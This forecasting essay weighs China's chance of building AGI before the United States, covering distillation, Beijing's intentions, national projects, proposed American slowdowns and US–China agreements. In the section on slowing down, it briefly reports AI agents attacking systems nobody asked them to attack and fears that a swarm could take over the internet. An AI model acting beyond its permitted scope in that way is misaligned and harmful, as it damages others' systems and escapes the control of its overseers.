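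Forecasters can also watch which country starts the next major change in AI. American laboratories introduced reasoning models and the current generation of agents, and Chinese laboratories followed within months. The fast-follower argument would be much less convincing if OpenAI and Google were hurrying to reproduce a new kind of Chinese model. American companies' use of MLA or GRPO is weaker evidence against it, because a follower can invent a more efficient way of doing what the leader already does.

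If American companies blocked most distillation for a year and China's lag stayed at six months, Chinese laboratories would clearly be making their own progress. The block would need to last a full year because the laboratories could keep using answers they had already collected. A long pause by all the leading American laboratories would be a better test, since a pure follower would slow down as it approached them. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to show much, and its American rivals are still releasing models that others can learn from.

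Until there is such evidence, a forecaster can give some weight to both explanations. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Chinese progress depends mostly on following the leading companies. Suppose also that China's chance of being first is 4% if it does and 16% if it doesn't, where the 16% is what a six-month lag and a six-month spread imply. China's overall chance is then 10%. The 4% is a guess, but it should not be zero, because a close follower could still win if the leading companies stopped or made a serious mistake.

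## What the two governments are trying to do

A laboratory that mostly copies others can still reach artificial general intelligence first if it makes a serious effort to overtake the leaders while they slow down. Governments can influence both conditions. Beijing could pool the country's chips in one project, and Washington could slow its own companies or agree on limits with China.

### Whether Beijing wants to be first

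CNAS considers four ways of interpreting China's approach to AGI and concludes that it is probably a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. But it is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and CNAS thinks it might never be.

In *China is running multiple AI races*, written for Brookings a month before he testified to Congress, Chan puts more weight on Beijing's other goals. The government's "AI Plus" initiative encourages factories, hospitals, schools and laboratories to use AI, and the latest five-year plan makes "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving cars, a target industry. Meanwhile, four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, much of it in the hope of reaching AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of a dozen experts Thompson (2026) interviewed for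 *How China Thinks About AI*, also believes that Xi Jinping sees AI mainly as a way to improve many industries, but he adds that AI is by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* disagrees. It describes AGI as a top priority of the Communist Party and finds "AGI-linked targets" in the AI Plus plan of August 2025. But the plan's best-known targets are for adoption of AI agents and smart devices, 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China could meet them with models much weaker than AGI.

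Part of the disagreement is about translation. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. A Beijing city policy from the same year seems to use the term in the weaker sense, general-purpose AI. How often the term appears in official documents is therefore weak evidence of how much the government wants AGI.

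Chinese officials and scientists may also expect to reach AGI by a different route. According to the policy journal American Affairs, supporters of embodied AI tend to doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and expect more from machines that learn by acting in the physical world. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that this view is gaining influence among top policymakers. It predicts that even if Beijing decides to race, China will not rush to build the purely software-based system that American laboratories imagine. More state money for AGI might then go to robots, which would help China most on tests like Metaculus's model car assembly.

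American claims about Chinese ambitions deserve some caution too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI services to the Pentagon, warned of the Chinese threat while pushing for more military spending on AI. Their warnings may be true, but their financial interest is a reason to check them against what Beijing has done.

### A checklist for Beijing's intentions

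In a small Manifold market, *CCP AGI‑Pilled by 2027?*, people bet on whether the Chinese Communist Party's top leaders will be "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. The market resolves YES if the leaders clearly meet three of five criteria by the end of 2026.

| Criterion | Evidence by early December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A central document sets a goal for AGI, distinct from other AI, with a rough date | Dated targets for AI adoption, but no clear one for AGI | No |
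| Top leaders treat AGI as likely and strategically decisive in three public speeches or articles | Xi has called for human control of AI, which is not a forecast of AGI | Apparently not |
| A national AGI programme or body exists, with at least 10 billion yuan or the status of a major national project | Local programmes and institutes, but no announced national one | No |
| An official document treats AGI as a separate danger and proposes specific controls | A 2025 safety framework discusses loss of human control, but covers AI in general | Arguably |
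| The state mobilises resources explicitly for AGI, for example through a fund of at least 100 billion yuan | A national venture fund intended to raise 1 trillion yuan, for many technologies | No |

At most one criterion appears to be met, so the market should resolve NO. Consistent with this, The Wire China reported in September 2025 that China's leadership had not made AGI a national target, and China-US Focus, a website run by a Hong Kong foundation, notes that the country's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept.

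The market's price was 40% in December 2025, so its ten or so traders thought a change within a year was quite possible. Since no change has happened, a forecaster who agreed with them then has a reason to lower China's chance of being first. The drop should be small, because the market counts only public evidence and a secret programme would not meet any of its criteria.

### What the companies want

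China's leading laboratories are much clearer about their goals than its government. Thompson writes that a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting shows DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng to be devoted to building AGI. Two years earlier, Liang had told 36Kr that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive within our lifetimes. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot describes its goal as "AGI and globalization". Z.ai also presents AGI as its mission, and Brookings names Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as another believer in AGI.

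Such statements can help a company attract investors and researchers, so they are weak evidence of how it spends its money. Chorzempa finds stronger evidence in earnings calls, where executives have to explain their plans to shareholders. On these calls, other Chinese developers talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Chinese researchers are also publishing more about what they call "L5" AI, which would direct its own improvement.

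Chorzempa considers himself an outlier in taking these ambitions so seriously, but even he thinks the laboratories still see themselves as fast followers. They expect American companies to solve the hard problems of security and alignment (getting AI to behave as its developers intend) and hope to reuse the solutions.

The companies' aims currently matter more to the forecast than the government's, because the companies train the models. Several of China's best laboratories name AGI as their goal, so it is hard to argue that China isn't racing at all. It is more plausible that the state is not yet giving them the resources to win.

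### A national AGI project

A national project could supply those resources by combining chips, researchers and data that now belong to rival companies. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. If its best laboratory has a fifth of China's share, and a national project took half and left the rest for customers, the project would have 2.5 times the laboratory's compute. Under Tadepalli's formula, which gives research compute an exponent of 0.45, the project would progress about 1.5 times as fast as the laboratory (2.5^0.45 ≈ 1.5).

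Merging the companies would take time. If the first six months of reorganisation halved the laboratory's pace, its lag would grow from six months to nine. The laboratory would then need another 18 months to catch up at 1.5 times the American pace. Assuming the six-month spread used throughout, China's chance of being first would be 7% if AGI arrived six months after the project began, and 50% if it arrived after two years. A national project is therefore a poor choice for a government that expects AGI within a year.

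These numbers are for a Chinese laboratory that makes all its progress through its own research. If 80% of the progress came from copying, the extra compute would speed up only the other 20%, and the lag would settle at just over five months.

A project could also slow research in ways that are hard to quantify. Chinese laboratories now try many approaches, and a single directorate might choose the wrong one. Officials might insist on Chinese chips, having already encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's. Large state programmes also attract corruption. In 2022, investigators detained several executives connected with China's national chip fund.

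The United States has considered a project of its own. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. A year later, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that also invoked the Manhattan Project. The mission links the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data, but its purpose is scientific discovery, not AGI. An American AGI project that combined three equally large laboratories would have three times the compute of any one of them, enough to make progress about 1.6 times as fast. But if it required security clearances, it could lose many of the Chinese-born researchers on whom American laboratories rely.

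A secret project would be hard to hide completely. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. Signs of a Chinese AGI project might include:

- leading researchers from several companies no longer publishing or attending conferences;
- Alibaba, Tencent and others cutting the computing power they rent to customers, although they have not lost any chips;
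- Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all ceasing to release weights within a few months;
- satellite images of a very large data centre with no known commercial owner.

Each of these signs could have a commercial explanation. For example, a company might stop releasing weights so it can charge for its best model. Two or three signs at several companies at once would be much better evidence. CNAS recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI, which would help with the second and fourth signs.

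### American plans to slow down

In 2026, American AI leaders began to argue for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave two reasons. The first was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

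Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access its employees have, so they can check what it is doing. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's. Amodei distinguishes this "pacing" from a halt, and thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk.

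Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A leading company has less to lose from a slowdown than its rivals, which is one reason to wait for actions before changing a forecast.

The White House chose a lighter approach, announcing an executive order and a voluntary accord with six AI companies on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, among other subjects (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating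 them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

Some members of Congress want stricter limits on AI. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the government to test the most advanced models before their release. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. Neither bill appears to have become law. The testing bill would mainly delay releases, so it would have little effect on who has AGI first. A moratorium that applied only to the United States would reduce its lead in compute, which is probably its largest advantage over China.

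In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators as in the September plan. The law would also slow progress at the frontier and set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first.

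So far the only definite delay is Anthropic's six-week wait before training its next frontier model. If every American laboratory had stopped all work for that long, the United States would have lost about six weeks of its lead. The actual loss is probably much smaller because only Anthropic is waiting. OpenAI and Google are close behind it and can maintain the American lead.

### How long a pause would use up the lead

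Suppose all American laboratories stopped improving their models while Chinese ones continued. An American lead of three to eight months would then last three to eight months if Chinese progress doesn't depend on American models, and longer if it does.

Let L be the lead in months and d the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying when the pause begins. As in Gan's model, the copied part shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap, while the laboratories' own research continues at a constant rate. If the two sides were moving at the same pace before the pause, the time China needs to catch up is:

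T = L × ln(1 ÷ (1 − d)) ÷ d

| Share of Chinese progress from copying | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 80% | 6 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 95% | 9 months | 19 months | 25 months |
| All | Never | Never | Never |

A pause could last even longer without using up the lead if it also cut off Chinese access to American models. If 80% of Chinese progress came from copying and all copying ended at once, China would advance at a fifth of its former pace and need 30 months to close a six-month gap. In practice, the effect would be weaker because Chinese laboratories could still use the model answers and papers they had already collected.

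What happens after the pause matters as much. The next table shows the case of a six-month lead and a six-month American pause, after which the American laboratories return to their normal pace. Gaps are in months of normal American progress.

| Share of Chinese progress from copying | Gap when the pause ends | Gap a year later | China's chance of being first with the later gap |
|---|---|---|---|
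| None | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 4.3 | 24% |
| 80% | 1.9 | 5.2 | 19% |

A one-sided American pause permanently erases the American lead if China copies nothing, but the United States regains most of its lead within a year if China copies a lot. Such a pause is therefore much riskier for the United States just before AGI than several years earlier, unless Chinese laboratories are already independent.

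Amodei's plan would slow development rather than stop it. Suppose the American laboratories are two years from AGI and slow to two-thirds of their normal pace to gain an extra year. They would finish in month 36, while a Chinese laboratory that was six months behind, copied nothing and kept its normal pace would finish in month 30. With a six-month spread, China's chance of being first would rise from 16% to 84%. But if 80% of the Chinese laboratory's progress came from copying, it would have to slow down too, and would stay about five months behind, with a 19% chance of being first.

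The share that comes from copying therefore matters far more than the exact length of the lead, but nobody has measured that share well. The evidence on distillation, original Chinese methods and reinforcement learning suggests that it is not close to 0% or 100%. A forecaster could start with a rough estimate of 50% and a wide range around it.

### Whether slowing down hands China the race

Thompson says he often hears people argue that America should slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China slows down too, and China won't.

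Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, takes this side and approves of Trump's insistence on winning. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) is also hostile to the plan. The calculation supports them if Chinese laboratories can advance without American help, because a one-sided slowdown long enough to gain a year would use up more than the whole American lead. Such a slowdown would also be hard to stop in time if it went wrong, because outsiders usually see a Chinese advance only when a company releases a model.

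Amodei agrees that a slowdown must not give up the American lead, so he would keep export controls in place while American companies slow down together. Stricter controls could offset part of the loss. If they reduced China's compute to a quarter of its present level, Tadepalli's formula implies that its own research would slow to about 54% of its former pace. That slowdown is larger than the American one in the example, so the United States would keep its lead. A cut that large is unlikely to happen quickly, because Chinese companies would keep the chips they already have.

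Another reply is that Chinese companies may be content to follow, in which case they would slow down when the frontier did. Chorzempa's description of them as fast followers somewhat supports this. But a company that follows to save money might try to take the lead if it saw a chance.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he argues that Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it, and asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination. Sheehan thinks the two countries face a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each fears that the other will gain if it holds back. But he also doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Both objections concern how much it matters who is first, so they should not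 directly change a forecast of who will be. They could affect it indirectly if they persuaded Washington that it could safely slow down.

The American debate can look like containment to Chinese officials, who have long described the chip controls as an attempt to hold their country back. Amodei wants to keep those controls while asking China to cooperate on safety. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that the United States should stop making it easier for the Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese official who reads both proposals could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to slow down only after making sure it will win.

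Some Chinese scholars still want an agreement. In an essay for CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, Xiao Qian criticises describing AI development as a race and argues that some risks are too large for any country to handle alone. Such views may have little influence on companies that are short of chips. If Beijing sees an American slowdown as containment, it is more likely to use the time to catch up than to slow down too.

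### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

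A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But when he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its chip rules just before the meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. The leaders are due to meet a fourth time this year, at a U.S. summit.

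None of this limits how fast either country can build AI. An incident channel might prevent a panic after an accident, and guardrails could mean anything from a list of principles to a ban on certain experiments. In June, Metaculus forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a treaty limiting AGI before 2030. The agreements since then are a reason to raise that estimate, but only slightly, given Trump's changes of position.

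### What a joint limit would do

If the two governments did agree on a limit, its effect on China's chance would depend on what it restricted.

A ceiling on capability would help whichever country is behind. If both countries promised not to train a model stronger than the best American one, American labs would have to stop immediately, while Chinese labs could continue until they reached the ceiling. This would have the same effect as a one-sided American pause. If America led by six months and 80% of Chinese progress came from copying, China would catch up after a year. If the ceiling lasted two years, the two countries' models would be equally capable when it ended, although America would still have more chips.

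A speed limit that applied equally to both countries would change much less. At two-thirds of the normal pace, China's lag would grow from six months to nine, because the same amount of progress would take longer. The spread would probably grow in the same proportion, which would leave China's chance of being first at 16%.

A **limit on data centres** could favour either country, depending on how it is set. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the two governments limit the gigawatts of new data centres they build. Suppose America had 35 gigawatts of AI data centres and China the equivalent of five, the present ratio of seven to one. If each could add ten, the ratio would fall to 45 to 15, or three to one. But Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia uses about 60% more power than Nvidia H100 servers for the same computing. At that efficiency, China's ten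 new gigawatts would provide as much computing as 6.25 gigawatts of H100 servers, and the ratio would be four to one. If each could instead expand by the same percentage, the ratio would stay near seven to one. China would presumably ask for equal additions and America for equal percentages.

All three limits would require inspections. Gigawatts are the easiest to check because large data centres are visible from space and need power lines. Capability is the hardest because a laboratory could keep its strongest model secret. If only one side obeyed the agreement, it would be slowing down alone, without the public debate that normally precedes such a decision. Forecasters should therefore pay more attention to the inspection rules than to the promised limit.

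An agreement could also change how the question resolves. Under the model wording, judges would annul the question if a limit kept AGI from arriving before 2041. If the two countries built AGI together, the result would count as a tie and the question would resolve No. A successful agreement could therefore lower the probability that AGI arrives and China is first, while raising China's chance of being first if AGI still arrives.

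### Decisions that would move the estimate most

A long American slowdown that China did not join would have the largest effect. In the example of a six-month pause, China's chance a year later was between 19% and 50%, compared with 16% without the pause. But an unlikely pause has little effect on today's forecast. At a 5% chance, it would add at most 1.7 percentage points, which is 5% of the 34-point difference between 50% and 16%. An announcement by one company should matter little unless its closest American rivals make the same one.

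A confirmed Chinese national project would be the next most important development, mainly for people who expect AGI after 2028. It would probably lower China's chance of being first during the project's first year and raise it later, especially if the project did original research instead of copying. If Beijing announced only a target date for AGI, without new chips or money, a forecaster should change the estimate by one or two percentage points at most.

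An agreement with China would matter most if it capped capability, because the United States would give up its lead while both countries stayed in the race. A binding American law that limited the pace of AI development would matter almost as much if the limits could not be suspended when a Chinese laboratory caught up. Forecasters reading such a law or agreement should first check whether it allows that suspension.
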